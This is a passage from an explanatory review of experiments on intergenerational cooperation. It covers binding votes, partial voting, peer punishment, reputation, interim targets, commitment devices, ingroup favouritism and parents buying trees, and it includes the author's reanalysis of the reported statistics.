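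The vote makes restraint easier for people who do care about later generations, partly because a conditional cooperator needs to expect restraint from only two of his partners instead of all four.

A player also risks less by voting for restraint than by restraining himself without a vote. If he takes 10 units instead of 20, he loses 10 units even if his partners empty the pool. If he proposes 10 instead of 20, he loses something only if his vote decides the result. When the other players propose either 10 or 20, his vote is decisive only if they are split two against two, and then it saves the pool. He therefore never gives up units without saving the pool, so his doubts about the rest of his generation no longer matter.

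A decisive voter has the same break-even level of concern for later players as an unregulated player who is certain that his restraint will save the pool. That level is 12.5%, or 5% if he trusts later generations to hold back too. His vote for restraint also takes 10 units from each of his four partners, so if he cares about them as much as about later players, the levels rise to 25% and 6.25%. Doubt about later generations still matters because the vote binds only the present one.

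### How many pools survived

Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools in each of seven conditions, with about 3,000 participants in total. In five conditions, all five players voted. In some of these, the researchers made cooperation less attractive by lowering either the continuation probability, so that fewer later players would benefit, or the limit, so that the present players had to give up more.

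| Who votes | Continuation probability | Limit for the group (fair share) | Groups | Groups that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 50 units (10 each) | 96 | 6 (6%) |
| All five | 0.8 | 50 units (10 each) | 74 | 74 (100%) |
| All five | 0.7 | 50 units (10 each) | 71 | 67 (94%) |
| All five | 0.6 | 50 units (10 each) | 61 | 54 (89%) |
| All five | 0.8 | 40 units (8 each) | 120 | 97 (81%) |
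| All five | 0.8 | 30 units (6 each) | 92 | 65 (71%) |
| Three of five | 0.8 | 50 units (10 each) | 99 | 32 (32%) |

The group counts are calculated from the sample sizes and percentages that Hauser and colleagues report. Some tables in their supplement assign the percentages to different conditions, but only the order given here gives whole numbers of groups. Groups that inherited an empty pool count as failures, although their members had no decision to make.

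With the original continuation probability and limit, all 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted, in one case for twelve generations. The vote also worked well in the harder conditions, but Hauser and colleagues estimate that lowering the continuation probability by 0.1 reduced the share of saved pools by 4.6 percentage points (p = 0.037), and lowering the limit by 10 units reduced it by 14.6 points (p < 0.001). These losses built up over time. In the first generation, neither change had a significant effect, and 19 or 20 of the 20 pools survived in every condition in which all five players voted.

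Once one group loses the pool, every later group in that game counts as a failure, so the percentages depend partly on how long the games happened to last. If every group that found a full pool had the same chance of saving it, that chance would be about 98% at a continuation probability of 0.7 and 96% at 0.6. It would be about 96% with a limit of 40 units and 90% with a limit of 30, compared with 23% without a vote.

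The lower limits also help to show that players who seemed cooperative were not just picking the middle number, 10. With a limit of 40 or 30 units, a median of 10 would have emptied the pool, and most groups chose a lower median.

Voters seem to have paid more attention to their own sacrifice than to the number of people who would benefit. At a continuation probability of 0.6, a decisive voter gives up 10 units, and later players gain 60 to 75 on average. With a limit of 30 units, he gives up 14, and they gain 80 to 120. In both cases, he must value a unit for a later player at between 12% and 18% of a unit for himself to accept the sacrifice, yet groups lost the pool more than twice as often with the lower limit. This comparison is only suggestive because few pools were lost. The early generations in Farjam's experiment also took the same amount however many generations came after them.

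### The counting rule and the change in behaviour

The vote changed the number of cooperators needed to save a pool, and it also changed how many people cooperated. With the vote, 88% of players proposed 10 units or less, up from the 68% who cooperated without it. If every cooperator chooses 10 units and every defector 20, the chance that five random players save the pool is as follows:

| | 68% cooperators | 88% cooperators |
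|---|---|---|
| All five must cooperate (no vote) | 15% | 53% |
| Three of five must cooperate (vote) | 81% | 99% |

The counting rule alone raises the chance from 15% to 81%, without anyone becoming more generous, and the additional cooperators then raise it to 99%. The change in behaviour alone would raise it from 15% to 53%. How much each contributed therefore depends on which is added first, but for a single generation the rule alone would have raised the chance much more than the change in behaviour alone.

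To last many generations, a pool must survive every vote, so its chance of surviving each one must be close to 100%. A pool with an 81% chance per generation would have only a 4% chance of surviving fifteen generations, while a pool with a 98.6% chance would have about an 80% chance. The counting rule can save most pools for one generation, but they would not last without a larger majority of cooperators.

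This estimate agrees well with a simulation by Hauser and colleagues. For each generation, they drew five participants at random and applied the voting rule to those participants' actual proposals. After fifteen generations, 84% of 10,000 simulated pools were still full.

The simulation is also a better guide than the real groups' perfect record. If each group had a 98.6% chance of success, all 74 would succeed only about one time in three, so the researchers were somewhat lucky. Their result is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 95% per group. At that rate, more than half of the pools would be gone after fifteen generations.

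### Why did more people vote for restraint?

Hauser and colleagues suggest that reassurance explains the rise from 68% to 88%. Everyone in a generation earns the same under the vote, so people who care about later generations need not fear that their partners will take advantage of them. The share was already higher in the first generation, at 88% with the vote and 66% without it. These players had seen no earlier vote succeed, so the rule itself must have changed their behaviour.

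The voting rule also reduced how much players could expect to give up by choosing restraint. A vote for restraint lowers a player's earnings only if it is decisive. If 88% of the others vote for 10 units, they split two against two only about 7% of the time, so a player who votes for 10 instead of 20 gives up about 0.7 units on average. In the unregulated game, a player who takes 10 instead of 20 always gives up 10. People who care only slightly about later generations might therefore vote for restraint but not choose it in the unregulated game, just as some might vote for a tax but never donate the same amount.

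The wording of the question also changed. Players in the unregulated condition answered how many units they wanted to take from the pool, while those in the voting condition answered how many they proposed that each player should take. The second wording invites people to think about what would be right for everyone, and this alone may have brought some answers closer to 10.

None of the conditions separates these influences. A version in which players first say how much everyone should take, and then each decide their own amount, would show how much the wording matters. In an article for the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Hauser and Rand also left open whether the vote had made more people feel responsible for the future or had given confidence to those who already did.

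### When only some players must obey the vote

In the partial voting condition, three players vote among themselves and each take the median of their votes. The other two don't learn the result and take as much as they like. The limit is still 50 units for all five combined.

If the three voters settle on 10 units each, the pool is saved only if the two free players take no more than 20 in total. If one free player takes 20 units and the other 10, the voters can save the pool only with a median of 6 or less. If both take 20, the median must be 3 or less. The voters must therefore guess how much the free players will take, so doubts about the present generation matter again.

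When the vote bound only some members of each group, 14 of the 20 first generations left a full pool, but only 32 of all 99 groups did. In the simulation, 1.5% of the pools survived fifteen generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues conclude that a vote must bind all decision-makers. They give the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, as an example of a partly binding agreement with little power.

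The conclusion is right for the long run, but the two simulated figures make partial voting look worse than it was. A survival rate of 1.5% after fifteen generations corresponds to about 76% per generation, far above the 23% without a vote. At a continuation probability of 0.8, only about one game in 23 would reach a fifteenth generation. After five generations, the average length of a game, about 25% of pools would survive with partial voting and 94% with full voting.

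Hauser and Rand go too far when they write that partial voting was about as bad as no vote. According to the supplement to the original paper, partial voting led to somewhat more sustainability than the unregulated game (32% of groups against 6%), and the difference is highly significant. In the first generation, 14 pools survived under partial voting, compared with 4 in the unregulated game. A partly binding rule can thus considerably delay the loss of a resource, which may help if later generations can improve the rule.

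The first generation also did better than the counting rule predicts. If 68% of the players cooperated, as in the unregulated condition, and nobody took less than 10 units, only about 35% of the pools would survive. To save 70%, about 86% of the players would have to cooperate. Either the free players and voters were nearly as restrained as under full voting, or some of them took less than their share to make up for others. Hauser and colleagues had instead expected some people to stop cooperating for fear that the free players would take too much. There is little sign of this in the first generation, but twenty groups are too few to settle the question.

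The partial vote was harder to understand than the other versions, which could have distorted the comparison. Only 52% of participants passed the quiz on its rules, compared with 67% for the simpler versions. If participants had needed to pass only the quiz for their own version, the partial voting groups would have consisted of people unusually good at following instructions. The researchers therefore gave everyone both a simple and a complicated quiz, and kept only those who passed both. The pass rates were then 49% for the partial vote and 54% for the simpler versions, a difference too small to explain the large differences in survival.

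### Does the result replicate?

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. They wrote down their plans in advance and chose one central result to test from each paper. For the intergenerational goods game, they compared the first generation under full voting and under no vote, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and a limit of 50 units.

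The replication had 110 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk and divided into 22 groups. It used the original software, and the original researchers approved the plan. The table compares the two experiments. The effect size *r* is a correlation, which would be 0 if the vote made no difference and 1 if every voting group saved its pool and every other group lost it.

| | Original | Replication |
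|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 110 |
| Groups | 40 | 22 |
| Effect size (*r*) | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The effect was 1.02 times as large in the replication as in the original experiment. If Camerer and colleagues split the groups equally between the two conditions, an *r* of 0.832 means that all eleven groups with a vote saved the pool, compared with two of the eleven without one. In the original experiment, the figures were 20 of 20 and 4 of 20.

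This is an unusually good result. Only 13 of the 21 experiments replicated, and the effects were on average about half as large as the originals. The researchers had also set up a market where other scientists could bet on which results would replicate. The final price implied a 96% chance for the voting result, the highest of the 21.

The replication by Camerer and colleagues confirms that a vote greatly increases the chance that one generation will save the pool. It did not test later generations, partial voting, or the lower limits and continuation probabilities. The original experiment provides the evidence that a vote keeps a resource intact over many generations, and that it fails if two players can ignore it.

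Players in the original game knew the exact limit, whereas climate scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would trigger a tipping point. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports that voting still works when players do not know exactly how much cooperation they need. This removes one of the more obvious objections to the original design, although the confirmation is not fully independent because Hauser worked on both experiments.

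### A caring majority and an authority to bind the rest

In *A caring majority secures the future*, a commentary published alongside the original paper, the economist Louis Putterman (2014) stressed that people passed resources on to later generations only when majority rule curbed the free-riders. This slightly overstates the difference voting made, because most players made a sacrifice even without a vote, and a few pools survived. Majority rule mainly kept those sacrifices from being wasted.

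The other condition, given in the title of Putterman's commentary, is that the majority must care. A binding vote imposes the majority's wishes on everyone, whatever those wishes are. In the experiment at the University of Bern, typically only half of the students kept to their fair share when the next group was at risk. Five such voters would save the pool half the time, so it would have about a 3% chance of lasting five generations.

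The larger the group, the more likely its vote is to match the majority in the population it is drawn from. With 68% cooperators, at least three of five voters cooperate about 81% of the time, and at least 51 of 101 almost always do. With 45% cooperators, a group of five still has a 41% chance of saving the pool, while a group of 101 has only about 16%. In a country of millions, the result would depend almost entirely on whether supporters of restraint were above or below half, even if only slightly. The 88% rate is well above half, but the players gave up at most a dollar or so, and the rate would probably fall if restraint cost them a noticeable part of their income.

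The main practical objection came from a reader of Hauser and Rand's article, which had described a good institution as a nudge, a measure that influences people's choices without forcing them. The reader replied that democratic government is coercive, and that the experiment gives reason for pessimism because there is no world government. Some states are democracies and some international bodies can make binding decisions, but no international body can force a dissenting state to cut its emissions. The world would then resemble the partial vote, in which the pools were gradually lost.

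This objection is convincing for the climate and for other resources that states share. In the experiment, the researchers imposed the rule, and no player could refuse to join, leave or take more than the median. States that negotiate a treaty can do all three. If a rule binds only those who consent to it, a single selfish state can stay out, and the group again needs all its members to cooperate instead of most of them. Players who want to take 20 units would lose most from a binding vote, so they have a strong reason to oppose introducing one.

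The objection has less force for resources within a single country. A parliament can limit fishing, logging or groundwater use and fine those who ignore the limit. Voters may still elect a government that abolishes it. The experimental groups could also abandon the previous generation's limit, since one generation's vote did not bind the next. Most of the pools still survived, because almost every new group contained at least three people who wanted to save them.

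## What works when no authority can bind everyone?

No authority can impose a binding vote on states that share a climate, so Lohse and Waichman looked for a remedy that players can apply to one another. They chose peer punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of another member of one's own group. Other researchers have tried public recognition, intermediate targets and investments that limit what later players can do. The experiments differ in who gains when players cooperate, which affects how much they reveal about sacrifices for later generations:

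| Remedy | Who gained from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Punishment within the group | Only later groups |
| Punishment that takes effect late | The players themselves |
| Public recognition | The general public, through an advertisement |
| Good opinion of people who favour later groups | Later groups, in an imagined game |
| Intermediate targets | The players themselves |
| Limits on what later players can do | Present and later players |

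### Punishment within a generation

Lohse and Waichman adapted the intergenerational goods game for the laboratory, with 420 students at two German universities. Each session had four groups of three, which played in turn, and players knew which group they were in. Members of the first group received 10 euros each and decided how much to put into a group account. The target was 15 euros, so the fair share was 5 each. If the group reached the target, the members of the second group received 10 euros each and made the same decision. Otherwise the game ended and all later groups earned nothing from it. The third group could secure 5 euros each for the fourth, which made no decision.

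Participants did not get their contributions back. If every group met the target exactly, each of the 12 participants would earn 5 euros, or 60 euros in total. If the first group kept everything, its three members would earn 30 euros between them and the other nine participants would earn nothing.

In 18 of the 35 sessions, players could punish their two partners after seeing what they had given. They could assign each partner up to two negative points. Each point cost the punisher 1 euro and the punished player 3 euros, although nobody's earnings could fall below zero. Players could not punish members of earlier or later groups.

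| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| First groups | 17 | 18 |
| Second groups that received money | 5 | 10 |
| Third groups that received money | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth groups that received money | 0 | 3 |
| Average contribution | 3.93 euros | 4.47 euros |
| Players who gave at least 5 euros | 68% | 79% |
| Players who gave nothing | 21% | 12% |

None of the differences in contributions is statistically significant at the usual level, but small differences matter when all three group members must contribute enough. If every cooperator gives 5 euros and everyone else gives too little, a group of three succeeds 31% of the time when 68% of people cooperate (0.68³) and 49% of the time when 79% do. Among the actual groups that had a decision to make, 29% succeeded without punishment and 55% succeeded with it.

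Lohse and Waichman report that punishment more than doubled the share of later groups that received money, from 7 of 51 to 18 of 54 (p = 0.018). Their test treats the three later groups in a session as independent, but if the first group fails, all three lose the money. Comparing only the first groups avoids this problem. Of these, 10 of 18 succeeded with punishment and 5 of 17 without it. If punishment had no effect, the probability of a gap at least that large would be about 0.18 by an exact test. Lohse and Waichman also simulated 10,000 sessions for each condition by drawing at random from the contributions players had made. In the simulations, punishment raised the share of later groups with money from 19% to 32%, a smaller improvement than in the real sessions. Punishment probably helps, but some of the doubling looks like luck in how the students were grouped.

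### Why punish someone who has done you no harm?

In an ordinary public goods game, a player who gives nothing makes his partners poorer. They may punish him out of anger, or to make him give more in the next round. In the intergenerational game, a free-rider harms later groups, who cannot punish him, and takes nothing from the people who can. He also decides only once, so punishing him cannot make him give more later.

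Each punishment point destroys 4 euros in total and helps nobody, because the group has already reached or missed its target. A selfish player would therefore never punish, and neither would a pure altruist. Yet 42% of players in first groups that missed the target punished, as did 33% in second groups that missed it. They mostly punished partners who had given less than the others. Groups that reached the target hardly punished.

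More than 90% of the punishers said they punished out of fairness to later groups. That may be true, but the explanation is also a flattering one to give afterwards. A player who gave 5 euros in a failed group had a personal grievance, since his money achieved nothing and a partner who gave nothing went home with twice as much. Such a grievance would also explain why players seldom punished when the group succeeded. Nobody punished in the third groups, where reaching the target no longer raised total earnings, but only two of those groups failed, which is too few to interpret.

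Whatever the motive, the threat was rather weak. A player who gives nothing instead of 5 euros would have to expect at least two points, a loss of 6 euros, before giving becomes the better choice. In failed first groups, the average player assigned 0.67 points, or about two points per group. That is just enough to deter one person who would receive both points, but not two people who hold back.

The cost of punishment also offset most of its gains. By a rough calculation from the averages, players assigned about 23 punishment points in the 18 sessions, which cost punishers and punished a combined total of up to 92 euros, or about 5 euros a session. Each time a first or second group reached the target, total earnings in the session could rise by 15 euros. These groups reached the target 15 times in 18 sessions with punishment and 7 times in 17 without, a difference of about 6 euros a session.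 Consistent with this estimate, participants' average earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.11).

Punishment would cost less if everyone expected the threat to be carried out, because then nobody would have to carry it out. Lohse and Waichman suggest combining punishment with other institutions that would make it more credible. They reasonably describe their result as "glass half empty or half full". With punishment, only 3 of 18 sessions reached the fourth group, whereas all 20 pools survived under Hauser and colleagues' binding vote.

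### When the punishment comes late

Sanctions outside the laboratory often take effect long after the offence. In theory, a delay could weaken punishment because the offender cannot react at once and may no longer connect his loss with what he did. Waichman and Stenzel (2019), in *When punishment strikes late*, studied punishment that reached players five periods after their partners had imposed it. It was still very effective at raising cooperation, but it was efficient only when players could clearly see which past contributions they were being punished for.

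This suggests that delayed punishment can still deter people, as long as they know why they are being punished. The experiment delayed the punishment but not the benefits of cooperation, so it provides little evidence about whether people will punish on behalf of later generations. In Lohse and Waichman's game, the bigger problem was a lack of that willingness.

### A good name as an early reward

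Jacquet and colleagues called for short-term incentives but tested none. The simplest such incentive is private profit. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, discuss the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom's argument that people should not wait for a global treaty, because many small cuts in energy use save money for the people who make them and together lower emissions. Someone who saves money by insulating their house has a reason to do it whatever the neighbours do. When a measure costs people more than it saves them, a good reputation might make up the difference.

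The Max Planck Society's *People want to be seen helping the climate* describes a 2006 experiment in which 156 students in Hamburg played in groups of six and could pay money into a climate account. The researchers doubled the money and spent it on an advertisement about the climate and simple ways to reduce emissions. The players got none of it back, much like players in the later tree condition, but the account had no target to reach.

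Players' payments were anonymous in every second climate round and visible to everyone in the others. Between these rounds, players could give money to one another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Before deciding, the donor learned what the possible recipient had paid in the public rounds.

Players paid very little for the climate anonymously and much more in public. They also preferred to give money to people who had paid, so a public payment brought a return within a few rounds. The half of the groups that had read scientific information about climate change paid more, both in public and anonymously.

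*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review of such experiments, reports the same pattern for donations to the children's charity UNICEF. In each round, players could give 2.50 marks to another player, who received 4 marks, and could then give 2.50 marks to UNICEF. Players who gave publicly to UNICEF were rewarded in the next round, and players gave much less when nobody could see their donations. A donation of 2.50 marks pays for itself if it raises the donor's chance of a later gift of 4 marks by 62.5 percentage points, or by about 21 points in each of three later rounds.

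Reputation therefore gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute to people who cannot repay him, because his contemporaries repay him instead. In principle, this can work when only later generations gain, provided that people can see who contributes and will deal with one another again. In another experiment in the review, players alternated between a public goods game and rounds in which they could help each other. Once players learned that no more helping rounds would follow, contributions to the public good collapsed.

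### Do people admire those who favour later generations?

In the Hamburg experiment, each donor gave away only his own money. A politician who protects later generations usually spends other people's money too, and those people may resent it. Inoue, Mifune and Saijo (2023) expected such resentment in their study, *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost for current others*.

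They asked people in Japan to imagine that they belonged to a group of two with a leader. The leader can take 2,400 yen for the group or only 1,800. If he takes the larger sum, both of the sums that the next group can choose from fall by 600 yen. He then divides the money between himself and his partner. Inoue and colleagues ran two studies, with 1,237 participants in total after they had removed inattentive ones. In the second, participants gave the leader these average ratings, where higher is better:

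| How the leader divides the money | He takes 1,800 yen and spares the next group | He takes 2,400 yen |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Equally | 5.89 | 5.55 |
| Mostly for himself | 3.62 | 3.70 |

Participants thought better of the leader who spared the next group, even when his choice cost them 300 yen under an equal split. His advantage was largest when they did not know how he would divide the money, and it disappeared if he kept most of it. Treating his own group fairly mattered far more to his reputation than sparing the next one. This suggests that leaders lose credit for protecting later generations if they leave most of the cost to their partners.

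People may rate leaders who spare the next group more highly because they expect those leaders to treat them well too. Inoue and colleagues tested this and found that participants expected to receive 48.1% of the money from a leader who had spared the next group and 45.5% from one who had not. This small difference accounts for little of the higher rating, so participants seem to value concern for later people in itself.

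But the participants only imagined losing money, and they could give a good rating without spending any. Inoue and colleagues note that only about 30% of groups choose the smaller sum when they play this game for real stakes. So praise alone is evidently not enough, or people do not expect to receive it. In the Hamburg experiment, by contrast, players backed their good opinion with money. The first of the two Japanese studies also found no significant difference when participants rated the decision instead of the person who made it.

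Reputation may also make punishment less wasteful. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, players who can both punish and withhold help from people with a bad reputation punish much less often, and direct the remaining punishment at free-riders. Given the choice, they prefer having both options to having only one. This could reduce the costs that Lohse and Waichman observed, but the evidence comes from games in which the players themselves gain from cooperation.

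### Targets along the way

Another way to bring consequences forward is to set a near-term target. Milinski and others tried this in 2011 with 57 groups of six, who played a version of the climate game. "Rich" players had a fund of 40 euros to pay from and an endowment of 60 euros, while "poor" players had 20 and 30 euros. As usual, each group had to pay in 120 euros over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing its endowments.

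In half of the conditions, the group also had to collect 60 euros by the end of round five. If it failed, each of the remaining five rounds carried a 20% risk of an extreme event that would take a tenth of everyone's funds and endowments. The following counts come from the reported percentages and numbers of groups:

| Members of the group | Reached 120 euros without an intermediate target | Reached 120 euros with an intermediate target |
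|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Three rich and three poor players | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Six poor players | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |

The starting sums explain much of the difference between rich and poor. Six poor players have exactly 120 euros in their funds combined, so they succeed only if each pays in their whole fund. Each then goes home with 30 euros, compared with an average of 23 if nobody pays. Six rich players who succeed go home with 80 euros each, compared with an average of 46 if nobody pays.

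The intermediate target clearly affected the timing of contributions, which rose until round five and then fell. More of the poor and mixed groups had reached 60 euros by then than without the target. In mixed groups, rich players also contributed more and made up for what poor players did not contribute, which they had not done without the target.

In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski called the result the first "positive stimulus" the researchers had found for climate negotiations. This is fair for the early payments but optimistic for the final target. Across all groups, success rose from 15 of 28 to 19 of 29, which could easily be chance. Even the improvement among the poor groups would arise with a probability of about 0.2 if the intermediate target made no difference. In the later Nottingham experiment, interim losses also led to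 earlier payments without making success more common.

Intermediate targets also depend on players suffering the early damage themselves. A generation that will be gone before the damage arrives doesn't have that reason to contribute. An interim target could motivate it only if missing the target brought an immediate penalty, and people would have to be willing to impose that penalty on behalf of their successors.

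### Limiting what successors can do

The remedies so far encourage the present generation to sacrifice. But people may also hold back because they expect a later generation to waste what they leave. In *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017) gave the first player a way to prevent this through a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a tempting option in advance.

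Three players, each representing one generation, take turns drawing on a resource that starts with two units. Each player can take one unit, which is worth 6 euros to him, or leave it. At the end, each player receives 8 euros if the climate is stable. This is certain if both units remain, has a probability of one half if one remains, and is impossible if none remains. A unit left is thus worth 4 euros on average to each player and 12 euros to the three together. A selfish player takes it, since 6 is more than 4.

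In the condition with the device, the first player can pay 1 euro to stop the other two from taking anything. It stands for investment in renewable energy that makes fossil fuels redundant. He can still take a unit himself. If the later players take whatever they can, his choices lead to these average earnings:

| First player's choice | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
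| Takes a unit, does not pay for the device | 6 euros | 6 euros | 0 euros |
| Takes nothing, does not pay for the device | 0 euros | 6 euros | 6 euros |
| Takes a unit, pays for the device | 9 euros | 4 euros | 4 euros |
| Takes nothing, pays for the device | 7 euros | 8 euros | 8 euros |

Without the device, a player who leaves his unit gives up 6 euros and the climate still collapses. With the device, even a selfish player pays the euro, because he earns 9 euros instead of 6. A generous player gives up only 2 of those 9 euros to double what the other two earn.

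The researchers had 120 students at Tilburg University play this version and four others. Each student first played every version once without learning the results. Later, eight groups played each version six times with feedback. The table gives the average share of the resource that groups left, calculated over every possible assignment of the three players to the three positions.

| Condition | First attempt | Sixth round with feedback |
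|---|---|---|
| No device | 21% | 14% |
| First player can pay to limit the others | 69% | 53% |
| First player decides for everyone at no cost | 41% | 46% |
| Taking even one unit is certain to ruin the climate | 36% | 52% |
| Players propose a plan for all three positions before learning their own | 43% | 69% |

The device more than tripled conservation at the first attempt and still made a large difference once players had experience. Players also earned more with it, even though it cost money. However, conservation fell to 53%, close to the 50% that a selfish first player would leave. The device prevents later players from using up the resource, but the first player can still take his own share.

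When the danger was certain, even selfish players did best if everyone left both units, yet certainty helped less at first than the device did. Players had to trust two successors to leave both units, and many evidently did not. The device removes the need for that trust. *Climate policy commitment devices* (2018), the published version of the study by Dengler and colleagues, likewise concludes that investments that lock the economy into carbon-free energy are an important way to secure cooperation over time.

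The game makes this easier than it is in practice. Its device prevents any later use of the resource, whereas cheap solar power only makes burning coal and oil less profitable. Each generation in the game is also just one person. In a generation with many members, each might leave the others to pay for the device, just as each might leave them to make the sacrifice.

In Dengler and colleagues' game, the first player gains from a stable climate himself, so even a selfish one benefits from restraining his successors. In the intergenerational goods game, a selfish player would have no reason to spend anything on a device that restrains them. A player who cares about later people would have a reason, because his sacrifice does more good if his successors are certain to hold back too. Dengler and colleagues did not test a device in a game where the people who pay for it get nothing in return.

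## What makes people give up more for later generations?

Binding votes and commitment devices mainly help people who already care about later generations. Other experiments try to make players care more. Some change who benefits, for example by choosing successors from the player's own group. Others keep the game the same but give players a text to read, a role to play or a chatbot to talk to. These methods cost little and need no authority, but most have much smaller effects than a vote.

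### Insiders, strangers and outsiders

In Wade-Benzoni's study, university staff left less money to students at another university than to colleagues at their own. Students and colleagues also differ in age, income and occupation, so it is unclear whether the staff left the students less because they were at another university or for some other reason.

Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, avoided this problem by creating groups that meant almost nothing. They showed 1,393 online participants 21 pairs of paintings, each with one by Klee and one by Kandinsky, and grouped people by the painter they preferred. Each participant then made the same kind of choice as the leaders in the study by Inoue and colleagues, but alone. They could take 3,600 points, which left a later participant with 900 fewer, or take 2,700.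 Some learned that the later participant preferred the same painter, some that this person preferred the other painter, and some learned nothing about the person.

In a second study, 1,781 people in Japan imagined making the same choice. The later participants were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality. The table shows how many people took the smaller sum:

| Later participant | Groups based on paintings | Groups based on nationality |
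|---|---|---|
| Member of the same group | 58% | 54% |
| Group not mentioned | 49% | 42% |
| Member of the other group | 41% | 27% |

All the differences from the middle row are statistically significant. People favoured their own group even when it consisted of strangers with the same taste in art. They also treated outsiders worse than people they knew nothing about. According to Imada and colleagues, people in experiments with a single generation usually favour insiders but rarely treat outsiders worse than other strangers.

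The stakes were very low. In the first study, 900 points were worth 45 pence, and only one participant in ten received a bonus. In the second, nobody was paid for their choice, so the larger gap between Japanese and Chinese successors may partly show what people like to say about a rival country. Participants also decided alone, so the studies do not show whether a group of insiders would reach a target more often.

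After choosing, participants rated how responsible they felt for later participants. People whose successors were insiders felt more responsible, and in both studies this feeling statistically accounted for at least part of their greater generosity. But people who have just taken the larger sum have a reason to play down their responsibility, so the ratings may be a result of the choice instead of its cause.

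Imada and colleagues warn that campaigns about distant places threatened by climate change, such as the island state of Tuvalu, could backfire. They suggest presenting climate change as a local problem. This could raise support, but if Schelling was right that most of the benefits will go to people in poorer countries, it would mislead people about who gains. They also think that telling people their choice affects everyone might help outsiders without provoking a backlash, but they did not test this.

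### A chance of inheriting the pool oneself

Players may also care more about the future if they could be part of it. Chang and colleagues had 430 students in Singapore play in groups of five, each group sharing a pool of 100 points worth 50 Singapore cents per point. Each student could take up to 20 points. If a group took 50 points or fewer, the pool refilled completely for its next users. Otherwise it refilled to only 70 points, and further overuse would shrink it again. Half of the groups learned that they had a 50% chance of being the next users.

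When students had this stake in the future, 46% took their fair share of 10 points or less, compared with 36% when they did not. If we treat the students as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

Self-interest cannot easily explain the improvement. Suppose that the most a player can take shrinks in proportion to the pool. If he overuses the pool and gets to use it again, he loses 6 points in the next part of the game. He has only a 50% chance of using it again, so he loses 3 points on average. Even if he had the same chance after every later part, his average loss would total only 6 points. A selfish player would not take 10 points instead of 20 to avoid that loss, even if he were sure that his restraint would save the pool. The stake may instead have made the next users easier to imagine or reminded students that someone would have to live with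 the result.

The improvement was too small to save most of the pools, as all groups except one took too much. Students then played a second version with five rounds, in which they could take up to 4 points a round and saw their group's running total. Only 8% took 10 points or less over the five rounds, compared with 41% in the single-decision version. The stake still helped slightly (11% with it, 6% without), but seeing how much the others took seems to have weakened restraint far more than the stake strengthened it. Everyone played the single-decision version first, so experience may also explain some of the decline.

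Chang and colleagues also played café chatter to some groups and nature sounds to others, while the rest sat in silence. Students with a stake in the future took less than students without one when they heard nature sounds or sat in silence, but more when they heard the chatter. Chang and colleagues suggest that the chatter made students feel part of a large crowd, in which the pool was unlikely to last until they could inherit it. They conclude that appeals to people's own future might backfire for problems that involve very many people, such as climate change.

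That conclusion needs more evidence. Each combination of stake and sound had only 14 or 15 groups. The reversal is statistically significant for group totals (p = 0.012) but not quite for individual choices (p = 0.059). Chang and colleagues inferred the students' loss of confidence from their behaviour, and a café recording is a very indirect way to make people think about the size of a group.

### Do parents give more when their children watch?

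Campaigners often mention children and grandchildren when they invoke future generations. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which reminding people of their own children made their behavior more environmentally friendly. They also report the objection that such reminders limit people's concern to their own family, even though climate change will harm everyone's descendants.

Fornwagner and Hauser (2021), in *Climate Action for (My) Children*, brought real children into an experiment. They set up a stand in public places in Innsbruck, Austria, and recruited 368 parents who had a child aged between 7 and 14 with them. Each parent received 69 euros and could spend any part of it on trees for the mountains near the city, at 1.50 euros each. The trees would probably live for at least 120 years. Before deciding, the parents watched a video about how trees remove carbon dioxide from the air.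 They then made their decision either alone or in front of an observer:

| Observer | Average number of trees bought (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.1 |
| An adult stranger | 37.1 |
| A child who was a stranger | 38.2 |
| The parent's own child | 39.6 |

Parents bought about 2.5 more trees when their own child watched than when nobody did, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). When Fornwagner and Hauser allowed for age, education, employment and other characteristics, the difference rose to 3.7 trees (p = 0.06). The experiment could hardly have found a large effect, because two thirds of all parents spent the whole 69 euros on trees. Even without an observer, parents bought on average more than 37 of the 46 trees available to them.

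The effect of the child's presence also does not measure how much parents favour their own descendants. The trees brought the same benefits in every condition, so parents who spent more in front of their child may have wanted to set an example or avoid looking mean. Having descendants seems to make little difference on its own. Parents with more children did not buy significantly more trees, and Fornwagner and Hauser cite earlier research in which parents were no more willing than other people to pay for climate protection.

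A press release from the University of Exeter (2022) also reported that parents who were sceptical about climate change did not spend more when their own child watched, but did when an unrelated child or adult watched. Hauser suggests that sceptics may expect their own children to agree with them or judge them less harshly. This is plausible, but the result comes from a small part of the sample.

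Fornwagner and Hauser's parents spent 83% of their money on trees, while players in the German tree condition gave up 24% of theirs. The gap could have many causes, including the video, the local forest and the choice of parents as participants. The parents also did not need to trust anyone, because 1.50 euros bought a tree whatever other people did, whereas a German player depended on the rest of the group. The comparison is loose, but it weakens the argument that the German groups failed because people do not care about trees.

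### Three texts about legacy

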